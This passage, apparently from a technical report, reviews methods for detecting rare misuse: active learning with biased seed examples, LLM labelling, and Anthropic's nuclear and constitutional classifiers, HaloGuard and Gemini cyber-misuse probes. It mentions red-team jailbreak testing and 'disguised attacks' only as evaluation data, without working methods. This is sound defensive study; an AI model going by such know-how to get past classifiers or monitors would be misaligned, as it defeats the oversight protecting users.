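where $u(x)$ and $l(x)$ are how common texts like $x$ are in the unlabelled pool and in the labelled set. A kind of positive that the keyword missed has an $l(x)$ near zero, so its ratio is very high even if it is rare in the pool. But the same is true of every harmless kind of text that nobody has labelled yet.

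### An experiment with known gaps

Silcock and Löwe compared these two rules, six others and random sampling on two datasets where they controlled what the first examples left out. One was a collection of social media comments, where the positives were hate speech against religious groups and made up 1.34% of the training comments. The other was a collection of news articles, where the positives were articles on world affairs and sport, cut down to 1%. Each run began with 100 labelled documents, half of them positives, and added 100 labels in each of ten rounds. The classifier was DistilRoBERTa, a compact version of RoBERTa. They ran each combination of dataset, starting set and rule 25 times.

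All 50 of the first hate speech examples targeted Muslims, the largest subgroup. The seven omitted subgroups, which included Jews, Christians and atheists, accounted for 240 of the 424 positives in the training data and 63 of the 110 in the test data. For the news articles, the first positives were all on world affairs, and sport was the omitted topic.

| Rule | What it selects | Hate speech: recall, omitted groups | Hate speech: recall, Muslims | Hate speech: F1 | News: recall, sport | News: F1 |
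|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Any text | 17% | 49% | 0.13 | 56% | 0.41 |
| Least confidence | Probability near 0.5 | 2% | 10% | 0.06 | 90% | 0.73 |
| BALD | Predictions that vary when parts of the network are switched off | 9% | 23% | 0.10 | 87% | 0.68 |
| Core-Set | Farthest from any labelled text | 16% | 30% | 0.10 | 90% | 0.69 |
| BADGE | Varied texts, favouring uncertain ones | 10% | 22% | 0.12 | 91% | 0.71 |
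| CAL | Similar to labelled texts but with different predictions | 14% | 20% | 0.12 | 86% | 0.70 |
| DAL | Least like the labelled set | 55% | 53% | 0.16 | 91% | 0.63 |
| Balanced DAL, version 1 | DAL, half from predicted positives | 37% | 34% | 0.18 | 91% | 0.67 |
| Balanced DAL, version 2 | DAL, from a pool with equal predicted classes | 12% | 29% | 0.14 | 90% | 0.72 |

On the news articles, every rule except random sampling recovered the omitted topic. Sports articles seem easy to recognise once people have labelled a few. On hate speech, DAL found 55% of the omitted groups' comments, compared with 17% for random sampling and 2% for least confidence.

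DAL's 1,000 hate speech labels included 101 positives, 94 of them from the omitted groups. It found 39% of all such comments in the pool by labelling 3% of it. The discriminator doesn't use the labels, but the classifier's vectors depend on them. Comments that shared some features with the known hate speech may therefore have stood out as unlike anything in the labelled set.

Silcock and Löwe argue that least confidence failed because the classifier confidently labeled comments against other religions harmless, so the method rarely selected them. Judging by their counts, this seems to be only part of the explanation. Least confidence selected 69 positives, about 27 of them from the omitted groups. Random sampling would find about eight from those groups on average, yet it led to much higher recall on them. Least confidence also did badly when the first examples were a fair sample of all eight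 groups, catching only 5% of positives.

The cause may be the negatives it selected, most of which presumably resembled hate speech. Training on so many of these could make a classifier less likely to flag any text. The recall figures come from yes-or-no decisions, so some of the differences between rules may come from the classifiers' thresholds. Comparing recall at the same false positive rate would show how much of the difference the thresholds explain.

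Ignoring the classifier's probabilities isn't enough to correct the bias. Core-Set also ignores them, but it selected few positives and did no better than random sampling on the omitted groups. Silcock and Löwe can't explain this result. Balancing DAL's selection by predicted class didn't improve recall, because only about 10% of the unlabelled comments that the classifier rated as hate speech were actually hate speech.

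### Why F1 barely changed

Random sampling, BADGE and DAL had F1 scores on hate speech that were not significantly below the best, although their recall on the omitted groups ranged from 10% to 55%. This is probably because precision was low, and the smaller of precision and recall largely determines F1. At a precision of 0.10, raising recall from 30% to 55% raises F1 only from 0.15 to 0.17. Silcock and Löwe point out that F1 also weights subgroups by size, so a classifier can score well while missing small ones, as with hidden stratification in medical images. That is a weaker explanation here, because the omitted groups made up 57% of the test positives.

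Precision on hate speech stayed below 20% for every rule. At DAL's overall recall of 54%, this means a false positive rate above 3%, or at least 240 false alerts among the 7,791 negative test comments. Reaching 50% precision at that recall would require a false positive rate below 0.8%. The task also has many hard negatives, because hateful comments counted as negative unless every annotator agreed that they targeted a religion.

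Silcock and Löwe can't say which tasks are at risk, because they tested only two and the bias persisted in only one. They suggest that whether it persists depends on how well the classifier separates the class. In the news experiment, 50–60% of the unlabelled articles that the classifier rated as positive were correctly rated, so a few labelled sports articles were enough for it to learn the topic. But the datasets also differ in other ways, such as whether the omitted examples form one large group or seven small ones. Real keyword searches are also likely to produce a less complete bias than a starting set with only one subgroup.

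A team that knows of several kinds of misuse could run the same test on its own log by leaving one kind out of the starting set and checking whether the loop finds it. Missing it would be a clear warning that the loop may also miss kinds nobody knows about, though finding it would not guarantee that the loop finds those too.

### Asking people to search

Attenberg and Provost (2009), in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, asked whether people should search for positive examples instead of labelling texts that a model has chosen. They wanted to keep advertisements off web pages with content such as hate speech or pornography, which can be as rare as 1 page in 10 million. They later published the work as *Why label when you can search?* (2010).

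On six datasets with 20 to 200 negatives per positive, adding equal numbers of positives and negatives found by search improved AUROC much faster than active learning. In a version with 10,000 negatives per positive, neither random sampling nor uncertainty sampling could reliably find a single positive in 10,000 labels. On posts from online discussion groups, uncertainty sampling improved quickly and then stalled because the model confidently classified some clusters of positives as negative.

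Search costs more per example than labelling, but it can be worthwhile even at several times the price. On the discussion posts, search and active learning were equally good value when finding an example cost about eight times as much as labelling one. At that price, searching first and switching to active learning once the improvement slowed worked better than either method alone. In practice, Attenberg and Provost could buy several hundred positive web pages, each for about twice the price of a label. The case for search is stronger on the imaginary service, where random labelling takes 100,000 labels per positive. If each label takes a minute, a person who needs a full working day to find each positive by search is still about 200 times faster than random labelling.

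The experiments favoured search because they simulated it by drawing positives at random from the whole class. Silcock and Löwe say no team can obtain such an unbiased starting set in practice. Real searchers find what they think to look for. Attenberg and Provost acknowledge this, and they found that fixed keyword filters introduced even more bias than human searchers. They suggest steering searchers away from examples that the model already recognises. If a team also uses a filter to collect its test set, the test set will lack the kinds of positive that the filter misses, and the classifier's recall will look better than it is.

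*Tradeoffs in sampling and search for early stage interactive text classification* reaches a similar conclusion using simulated users. Search helped find useful first positive examples and didn't make the classifier generalise worse. But because the examples weren't chosen at random, it was harder to get an unbiased estimate of the classifier's performance.

### Looking near known positives

*AnchorAL* (Lesci and Vlachos, 2024) automates the search. It converts every text once into a vector that represents its meaning. In each round, it picks ten varied labelled examples, called anchors, from each class and retrieves the 50 unlabelled texts nearest to each anchor. With two classes, this gives at most 1,000 texts, and an ordinary active learning rule chooses which of these to label instead of searching the whole pool.

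AnchorAL's main benefit is speed. In one test, 0.09% of a large collection of Amazon product texts concerned agriculture. Least-confidence selection from the whole collection produced 475 labelled texts in six hours. With AnchorAL, selection took under five minutes in total, and the six-hour run produced about 3,700 labelled texts. Using anchors to choose the smaller pool also matters. When Lesci and Vlachos replaced the anchors' neighbours with 1,000 random texts, the method's score on the rare class fell by more than half. Retrieving 5,000 neighbours per anchor instead of 50 also lowered the score, because more of the retrieved texts were negatives.

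Lesci and Vlachos chose varied anchors so that their method would reach new clusters of positives, and it did find more positives than the alternatives. But they didn't measure which kinds it found, and they drew their starting positives at random from the rare class. If all the known positives contain the same keyword, their neighbours may include positives that express the same thing in other words. Misuse on a different subject would probably not be near any of the known positives.

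### A language model as the labeller

Another option is to have a language model label far more texts than people could. Barbosa, Gondhali and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Effective LLM-based Approach to Identify Wildlife Trafficking in Online Marketplaces*, did this for listings of animal products. A search for "shark" on eBay also returns toys, shirts and Shark vacuum cleaners. Having GPT-4 read every listing was too expensive, so they had it label a small sample and trained a BERT classifier on those labels.

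The method, called LTS, chooses the sample in steps. It first groups the listings into clusters by topic and keeps a count of wins and losses for each cluster. In every round, it draws a random number for each cluster $i$,

$$\theta_i \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha + \text{wins}_i,\ \beta + \text{losses}_i)$$

and takes listings from the cluster with the highest number, giving priority to those that the current classifier rates as positive. GPT-4 labels them and the classifier trains on the result. If its F1 on a validation set improves, the cluster gets a win. Otherwise it gets a loss, and the method goes back to the previous classifier.

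This is a bandit algorithm, a way of dividing effort between options that have worked well and options that are still uncertain. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, a cluster with three wins and one loss gets an average draw of 0.67, and an untried cluster gets 0.5. With only these two clusters, the method still picks the untried one a third of the time. It can therefore pick clusters that contain no known positives, which a keyword search would not do.

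| Listings sought | Listings collected | Cost of GPT-4 reading all (US dollars) | Accuracy, LTS | F1, LTS | F1, keyword sample | F1, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark and ray products | 14,533 | 320 | 94.6% | 0.873 | 0.780 | 0.946 |
| Small leather products | 152,495 | 3,350 | 85.4% | 0.855 | 0.776 | 0.850 |
| Any animal product | 699,907 | 14,000 | 92.8% | 0.816 | 0.685 | 0.827 |

For each of the first two tasks, LTS needed 2,000 GPT-4 labels, which cost about $40. The classifier came close to GPT-4 on leather and on animal products in general, but not on sharks. On sharks, training on a keyword sample instead gave higher precision than LTS (94% versus 84%) but lower recall (67% versus 90%), which is the pattern that Silcock and Löwe warn about.

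Results depended heavily on the quality of the labeller. F1 fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 when GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-4, and to 0.40 on animal products with the smallest Llama model. A smaller classifier also learns the labeller's mistakes, so any kind of positive that the language model fails to detect will be missing from the training data, however well the sampling works.

LTS also relies on about 500 listings per task that experts labelled by hand. If these listings both decided the wins and produced the final scores, as the paper's description suggests, the scores are somewhat too high. The validation set also limits what the bandit can discover, because finding a new kind of positive improves F1 only if the validation set contains that kind. Nearly a fifth of the test listings for animal products were positive, and the classifier wrongly flagged 3.8% of the negatives. At that error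 rate, its precision would fall from 84% to about 52% if only 5% of listings were relevant, as in some of the group's crawls.

### Starting from a foundation model's predictions

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors*, use a large pretrained model to decide which examples people need to label at all. Their method, PriorAL, multiplies the large model's probability $p_k$ for each class by the probability $q_k$ from a small classifier in training, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

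$$\bar p_k = \frac{p_k\,q_k}{\sum_j p_j\,q_j}$$

If the large model gives "misuse" a probability of 0.9 and the small classifier gives it 0.4, the combined probability is 0.86. When the combined prediction is confident, PriorAL accepts the large model's label without human review. People label examples only from the rest, starting with those the small classifier is least certain about.

Zhang and colleagues report that PriorAL needs less than half as many labels as the best existing method, but the clearest evidence comes from images. On one dataset of photographs, PriorAL reached 67.9% accuracy (averaged over classes) with 10% of the images labelled, while the best alternative reached 65.9% with 20%. A small model trained only on the large model's predictions, with no human labels, reached 67.5%, so nearly all of the saving in this case came from the large model being good at the task before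 active learning began.

On text, the large model was Llama 3.1 8B, and its predictions were much worse. The small classifier, trained on those predictions alone, sorted questions into six types with 43% accuracy. PriorAL reached 96.2% with 20% of the questions labelled, barely ahead of Core-Set's 95.4%. For this, Zhang and colleagues had to treat 99% of the pool as uncertain. When they treated only 80% as uncertain, accuracy fell to 77.4% because the small classifier trained on many wrong labels. A stronger language model could give better initial predictions.

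PriorAL needs care in misuse detection because it scales down the uncertainty of examples in rare classes. It multiplies each example's uncertainty by the size of its predicted class divided by the size of the largest predicted class, then decides which examples are uncertain. If the large model predicts 100 cases of misuse for every 10,000 harmless ones, the uncertainty of each predicted case of misuse shrinks by a factor of 100, so PriorAL will usually accept it as a positive without human review. This gives the small classifier more examples of the rare class, but when positives are very rare, most of those predictions may be false.

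A large model's predictions don't depend on which keyword a team used, so the team could use them to find kinds of positive that the first examples missed. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. They drew their first labelled examples at random, which could include some of each class because even the rarest classes made up about 1% or more of their text datasets. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, a similar random sample would almost certainly contain no positives.

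## Anthropic's nuclear weapons classifier, built without real examples

When real examples of a problem are so rare that even a large random sample contains none, a team can write its own examples. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, did this in 2025 to detect conversations about building nuclear weapons. It worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency within the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear stockpile. The two could not share everything with each other, because some of what NNSA knew about dangerous questions was classified and Anthropic had to protect the user data in its conversations.

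### Indicators, synthetic prompts and expert checks

NNSA staff first spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment, according to Anthropic. They then wrote a list of risk indicators that separate possible weapons development from harmless discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote it at a classification level that let Anthropic see it.

Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that scores conversations in real time. It then generated hundreds of synthetic prompts, some concerning and some harmless, from examples that NNSA supplied, and ran them through the classifier. NNSA's experts checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic revised the classifier in response, and the two organizations repeated the cycle.

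Building the classifier without real examples kept user conversations at Anthropic and secrets at NNSA, but it limited what the test could measure. The classifier and the test prompts both came from material that NNSA could share, so any warning sign too sensitive to list is probably missing from both. A high score shows that the classifier applies the list of warning signs well, but the test can't measure how many real attempts the list would cover.

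### What about 300 prompts can show

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that, in a test, the classifier had flagged 94.8% of the concerning prompts and none of the harmless ones, and that 96.2% of its labels were correct. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier labelled the other 5.2% of concerning prompts harmless. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first described these as harmless conversations labelled harmful, then corrected the error.

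Anthropic did not publish the number of harmless prompts, but the three percentages are enough for an estimate. If every prompt had one of two labels and there were no false positives, all the errors were missed positives. With a share $s$ of concerning prompts,

$$0.052\,s = 0.038, \qquad s \approx 0.73$$

So about 73% of the 300 prompts, or roughly 220, were concerning, and the other 80 or so were harmless. The classifier missed 11 or 12 of the concerning ones.

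The classifier raised no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts, but by the $3/n$ rule, its false positive rate could still be almost 4%. This bound assumes the prompts were drawn independently from real traffic. Prompts generated from a smaller set of examples probably resemble each other, so 80 of them may provide less information than 80 separate conversations would. The recall estimate is more precise, with a 95% interval of about 91% to 97%, but it also applies only to prompts like those in the test.

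Most conversations with a chatbot have nothing to do with nuclear technology, and the classifier should rarely flag those. The harmless prompts in the test were closer to hard negatives. If 1 in 1,000 of the imaginary service's 10 million daily sessions touched on nuclear topics, almost always harmlessly, the test result would be compatible with anything from no false alerts to about 370 a day. With one real weapons request a day, 370 false alerts would bring precision below 0.3%. Showing that there are at most ten false alerts a day would take 3,000 harmless prompts on nuclear topics.

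Anthropic revised the classifier after seeing its mistakes on synthetic prompts, so a score on those same prompts would be too high. In its announcement, Anthropic calls the test preliminary and does not say whether the final figures came from new prompts.

### False alarms from the news

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. The classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East that had brought nuclear weapons into the news. This is distribution shift among the negatives. A major news event increases the number of harmless conversations about nuclear weapons and can also make them less like the ones in the test. The larger number of harmless conversations would alone produce more false alerts, even if the false positive rate stayed the same.

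Hierarchical summarization corrected these errors by reviewing several flagged conversations together. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues had introduced the method in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* to oversee AI that operates a computer, and they described it as early research. Reviewing conversations together supplies context that a single conversation lacks. One question about a country's uranium enrichment may look suspicious, but fifty similar questions on the day of a news report are easier to recognise as interest in current events.

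Like OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, the reviews can remove false alerts but can't increase recall, and they would lower it if a summary wrongly cleared a concerning conversation. Anthropic doesn't report how many alerts the summaries removed or how often they were wrong, so the evidence is one example of the method working.

### Real testers, but no known real misuse

The only true positives that Anthropic described came from its own red teamers, who look for weaknesses by acting as attackers. They were testing Claude with deliberately concerning prompts and did not know that the classifier was running, and it correctly flagged their prompts. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because the red teamers had not written their prompts to test the classifier. It shows that the classifier can detect concerning requests in live traffic.

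Testing by professionals doesn't show how well the classifier would detect somebody who really wanted a weapon, because testers may ask different questions, and ask them more openly. Anthropic also doesn't say how many of the testers' prompts the classifier missed. If the classifier had flagged all of 50 such prompts, we could be 95% confident that its recall on prompts of that kind was at least 94%.

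Planted prompts are still the most practical way to measure recall on something this rare, because random sampling would require far too many labels. A lack of known attempts is also hard to interpret, since it could mean nobody tried or the classifier missed those who did.

Later accounts do not settle this question. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases of misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, which include biology and conventional weapons but not nuclear weapons. The company selected these cases as especially notable or novel, so the omission is only weak evidence that no nuclear misuse occurred.

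The AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* relays a more basic objection from Heidy Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, who has a background in nuclear safety. Khlaaf argues that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. If the model can't give useful help, a missed request does little direct harm, and a lower threshold would bring more false alerts for little benefit. An alert could still be a useful sign that somebody is trying to build a weapon, even if the model's answer is poor. The published test doesn't address Khlaaf's objection, because it measured only whether the classifier recognised requests.

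Future revisions may also be harder. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* reports that the Department of Energy then said it was reviewing its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. Without NNSA's experts, Anthropic would have no obvious way to check new synthetic prompts against classified knowledge.

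### Training data from written rules

Anthropic has published more about another family of detectors that it built from a written list. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this list a constitution and includes both permitted and forbidden content in it. In the paper's chemical weapons example, the constitution permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids acquiring restricted chemicals.

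A language model without refusal training writes requests for every category on the list, followed by harmful and harmless replies. A second model removes any refusals. Translation and paraphrasing then put the same content into many forms. To reduce false positives, Sharma and colleagues also added harmless text collected from contractors instead of Anthropic's users. To cover a new danger, a team edits the list and generates new data.

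Listing permitted topics provides harmless training examples that resemble harmful ones (hard negatives), and Sharma and colleagues consider it essential for limiting wrongful refusals. A classifier trained only on weapons requests and everyday chat could learn to flag any mention of a toxic chemical. Training on the high-school chemistry examples penalizes that rule.

One of their classifiers has to judge a reply while the chatbot is still writing it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If $p_t$ is the estimate after $t$ tokens and $y$ is the label of the whole reply, training minimises

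$$\lambda L_{\text{text}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{loss}(y, p_t)$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which regularises the model. The chatbot stops as soon as the score passes the threshold, so a 500-token reply gives the classifier 500 chances to raise a false alarm. If these chances were independent, a false positive rate of 0.05% per reply would allow only one false alarm per million tokens. Neighbouring scores are strongly related, which makes the real requirement less severe.

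A label for the whole reply causes another problem. Suppose two replies open with the same harmless paragraph and only one becomes harmful. If both are equally common in training, the best estimate during that paragraph is 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, addressed this when they trained a cheaper detector, by weighting the loss at each token by

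$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{z_s/\tau}}$$

where $z_t$ is the log-odds of harm, averaged over 16 tokens, and $\tau$ was 1. A passage with log-odds of 3 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with log-odds of −5. The detector can therefore rate the opening as harmless at almost no cost, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless reply is expensive. The averaging prevents one odd token from stopping a reply by itself. In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers, the weighting and the averaging each improved detection, and using both worked best.

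Cunningham and colleagues trained this simple detector on about a quarter of their synthetic examples because using more brought no improvement. They suggest that data closer to production traffic could still yield better classifiers. OpenAI's experience supports this, since labelled production texts helped its moderation classifier far more than synthetic ones did.

### Refusals and cost on real traffic

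Sharma and colleagues report that an improved version of the first Constitutional Classifiers, built for chemical weapons, increased refusals on Claude's production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing than running the model alone. That increase in refusals would be 38,000 more a day on the imaginary service. In automated tests, the model with classifiers refused over 95% of new attempts to get forbidden information, compared with 14% for the model alone.

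Cunningham and colleagues compared four later systems for detecting misuse related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their "last generation" system classified requests and replies separately, while the exchange classifier reads each reply together with its request. The last two systems screen all traffic with a detector that needs little compute and pass only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the production version, this first detector is a probe, which reads the chatbot's internal activations and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The last column shows how many serious weaknesses red teamers found, meaning methods that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

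| System | Computing cost relative to last generation | Refusals on production traffic | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Production version | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The production version uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. If the previous generation added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, as in the first paper, the production version would add about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because the underlying models changed.

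The evidence for fewer refusals is less clear-cut. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the first paper's 0.38%, but their own version of the last generation already had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of the drop came before the new designs. The two intermediate systems also refused less than the production version. The two papers used different rules, so their figures are not fully comparable.

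The weaknesses found are too few to rank the systems with confidence. One weakness in 198,000 queries gives a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the last generation's rate of 0.019. The researchers also changed the target questions and tester payments between some systems.

The 0.05% figure comes from a month of real use, from December 2025 to January 2026, when the system scored traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything. It includes both correct and mistaken flags, so the false positive rate can't be much higher. At that rate, the imaginary service would still get 5,000 alerts a day. Even if those included all 100 daily cases of misuse, precision would be 2%. Weapons requests are presumably much rarer than the misuse assumed here.

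An average over all traffic also does not show which users the false positives affect. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifiers did, and scientists are a small share of a chatbot's users. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes exemptions for vetted customers whose legitimate work requires them, including up to 10,000 for one large life sciences company. A false positive rate for biologists would be more useful to such customers than the overall rate of 0.05%.

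The same report mentions that Anthropic has given less priority to offline monitoring because it did not find the results actionable enough. Offline monitoring searches for misuse after the fact, using slower and potentially better classifiers. Giving it less priority may be a reasonable use of staff time, but it also means less checking of what the real-time classifiers missed.

### Real cases from biology

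Anthropic's biological classifier has caught real requests of concern. In May 2026 it blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on the transmissibility and immune evasion of the chikungunya virus. The application named a military research institute. The alert gave Anthropic's investigators a starting point, and their investigation led to a platform that served dozens of life scientists.

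Whether this was a true positive depends on what the label means. The request clearly belonged to a restricted type of research, but Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and similar work could lead to better vaccines.

In two other cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign venoms and toxins. The classifier let most of the work through, as intended, because it is designed to keep novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these projects concerned new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in such technical work, so it can't allow all the beneficial uses while preventing all the harmful ones. The router attacks in the KDD data posed the same problem. Anthropic proposes adding information about the user, by offering the most advanced biological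 capabilities only through programs for trusted users.

### HaloGuard names the rule

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier from the company Astroware AI that applies the same approach to a much wider range of misuse. Anyone can download it, in versions with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. It reads only the user's request and reports which policy the request appears to break and a confidence score. For example, an operator could automatically block a request labeled as cyber abuse with high confidence, and send one labeled as regulated professional advice with lower confidence to a reviewer.

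Its constitution has 46 policies, 29 harmful and 17 harmless, divided into 2,940 subcategories. Each harmful subcategory lists the words it shares with legitimate requests, such as "accelerant" for arson, and the legitimate uses most easily confused with it, such as fire investigation. A language model then writes pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, that share a topic and vocabulary but differ in intent. Each pair also imitates the length and tone of a real prompt, so that the label can't be guessed from the subject or from an artificial style. Of the 1.26 million training examples, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful policy, and 17% are ordinary requests.

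The subcategories guide the writing of training data, but the model chooses among 75 labels, each of which combines "safe" or "unsafe" with a policy. This is a form of training on fine labels and deciding on coarse ones. HaloGuard takes its verdict from the single most probable label instead of adding up the probabilities of all unsafe labels. It can therefore call a request safe even when the unsafe labels together are more probable, or make the opposite error.

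Averaged over seven public benchmarks, the smaller version has a false positive rate of 4.3% and misses 9.5% of unsafe prompts. The larger version lowers the false positive rate to 3.5%. Both false positive rates are far above the 0.05% of Anthropic's production system, but the comparison is unfair to HaloGuard, which covers many more kinds of misuse and was tested on many borderline prompts. If the smaller version had the same error rates on the imaginary service, it would raise about 430,000 false alerts a day, and only about 1 alert in 4,750 would be true.

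A review of HaloGuard's errors concluded that most of the apparent misses were labelling mistakes in the benchmarks. That is plausible, since the benchmarks define "unsafe" differently. But such a review, like OpenAI's search for mislabelled training examples, cannot find errors that the classifier and the labels share. Correcting only the labels that HaloGuard disagrees with would raise its score without showing how much misuse it overlooks.

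## Google DeepMind's detector of cyber misuse in Gemini

A probe, like the one in the first stage of Anthropic's production system, reads the chatbot's internal activations, whereas HaloGuard reads the text of a request. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, drew on their findings for the probes it has since added to user-facing versions of Gemini. The published results come from test sets, not from live use.

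### What a probe reads and what it costs

A language model represents each token of its input as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. A probe uses these activations as its features. Kramár and colleagues took them from a layer halfway through the model. The simplest probe multiplies the activations $x_j$ of each token $j$ by learned weights $w$ and averages the results over all $n$ tokens:

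$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot x_j$$

This is logistic regression on the average activations.

Gemini has to compute the activations anyway to answer the user, so the probe adds only its own arithmetic. If each token has 5,000 activations, the simple probe needs 5,000 multiplications per token. A separate language model with 10 billion parameters would need about 10 billion to read the same token. The best probes first pass the activations through a small neural network, but they still use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation a language model would.

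Cyber misuse is hard to detect because attackers and defenders ask about the same things. In these datasets, asking how to carry out a SQL injection counts as an attack, but asking how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a software flaw, or asking to have one's own code checked for vulnerabilities, counts as harmless. Requests for code checks also resemble ordinary coding requests, which are far more common than either attacks or security questions.

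### Which data the probes trained on

| Data | Training | Setting the threshold | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | yes | yes | yes |
| Ordinary long prompts | no | no | yes |
| Hard negatives: harmless security questions and conversations | yes | no | yes |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Attacks that develop over several turns | yes | no | yes |
| Long prompts containing an attack | no | no | yes |
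| Disguised attacks | no | no | yes |

Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short attacks and the short hard negatives. The conversations are synthetic. The researchers made the long prompts by adding whole code repositories to short requests, so the harmless long prompts average over 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, the harmful request comes at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The disguised attacks either use known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, or hide the request in a story that Gemini wrote.

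The training mix had only 3,175 prompts, 62% of them attacks. Even the ordinary short prompts differ between stages, with no coding requests among those used to set the threshold and only coding requests among those in the test. The test therefore measures how a threshold performs on traffic unlike that used to choose it.

### How the threshold weighs errors

Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted error, and compared detectors by the same measure on the test data. If $F_o$ is the average false positive rate on ordinary prompts, $F_h$ the average on hard negatives and $M$ the average share of attacks missed, the published totals match

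$$\text{error} = \frac{50F_o + 2F_h + 5M}{57}$$

When Gemini 2.5 Flash itself reads the prompts as a classifier, these averages are 0.5%, 16.9% and 11.5%, which gives an error of 2.04%.

One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. False alarms on ordinary prompts get the most weight because nearly all real prompts are ordinary. The formula uses rates instead of counts, so its weights have to account for how common attacks are. If attacks have prevalence $\pi$, the weights suit an operator who considers a miss as bad as roughly $0.1/\pi$ false alerts. On the imaginary service, that is 10,000 false alerts per miss, so the weighting is less strict about false alarms than the factor of ten suggests.

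Hard negatives have a low weight because Kramár and colleagues consider occasional false alarms on them acceptable, though security professionals may disagree. The probe the researchers selected for further tests flagged 6.7% of the short hard negatives and 11.5% of the conversations.

The detectors' ranking also depends on the weights. With misses weighted at 1 instead of 5, the selected probe's error was 0.88%, compared with 1.32% for Flash and 0.94% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the final weights, both language models had lower errors than the probe. A probe's threshold can be adjusted to suit the weights, but the prompted language models gave fixed yes-or-no answers. With the stricter threshold, the probe flagged 0.21% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%, but it missed 16.7% of short attacks instead of 8.6%.

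### Why averages lose a short passage

Suppose a probe gives harmful tokens a score of 8 and ordinary tokens −2, and flags inputs that score above 0. A short attack has 100 harmful tokens and 100 ordinary ones. A long attack has the same 100 harmful tokens and 99,900 ordinary ones.

| Method | Short attack | Long attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 | −1.99 |
| Attention, with harmful tokens weighted 100 times as heavily | 7.9 | −1.1 |
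| Maximum | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The long attack's mean is almost the same as a harmless input's −2. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but ordinary tokens can still outweigh the harmful ones if there are enough of them. Training on short prompts wouldn't correct this, because the probe already classifies those confidently.

Extra ordinary tokens do not change the maximum unless one of them scores high by mistake. If each ordinary token had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm would be 0.02% for a 200-token prompt and 59% for a 900,000-token prompt.

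MultiMax, one of the new designs, adds up the maxima of several learned scores. Another design, the maximum of rolling means, computes an attention-weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest one. With equal weights, one stray token scoring 8 among nine scoring −2 gives an average of −1 and no alert, while ten harmful tokens in a row that each score 8 still average 8. Kramár and colleagues selected this design.

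| Detector | False alarms, ordinary short | False alarms, ordinary long | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.53% |
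| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 2.21% |

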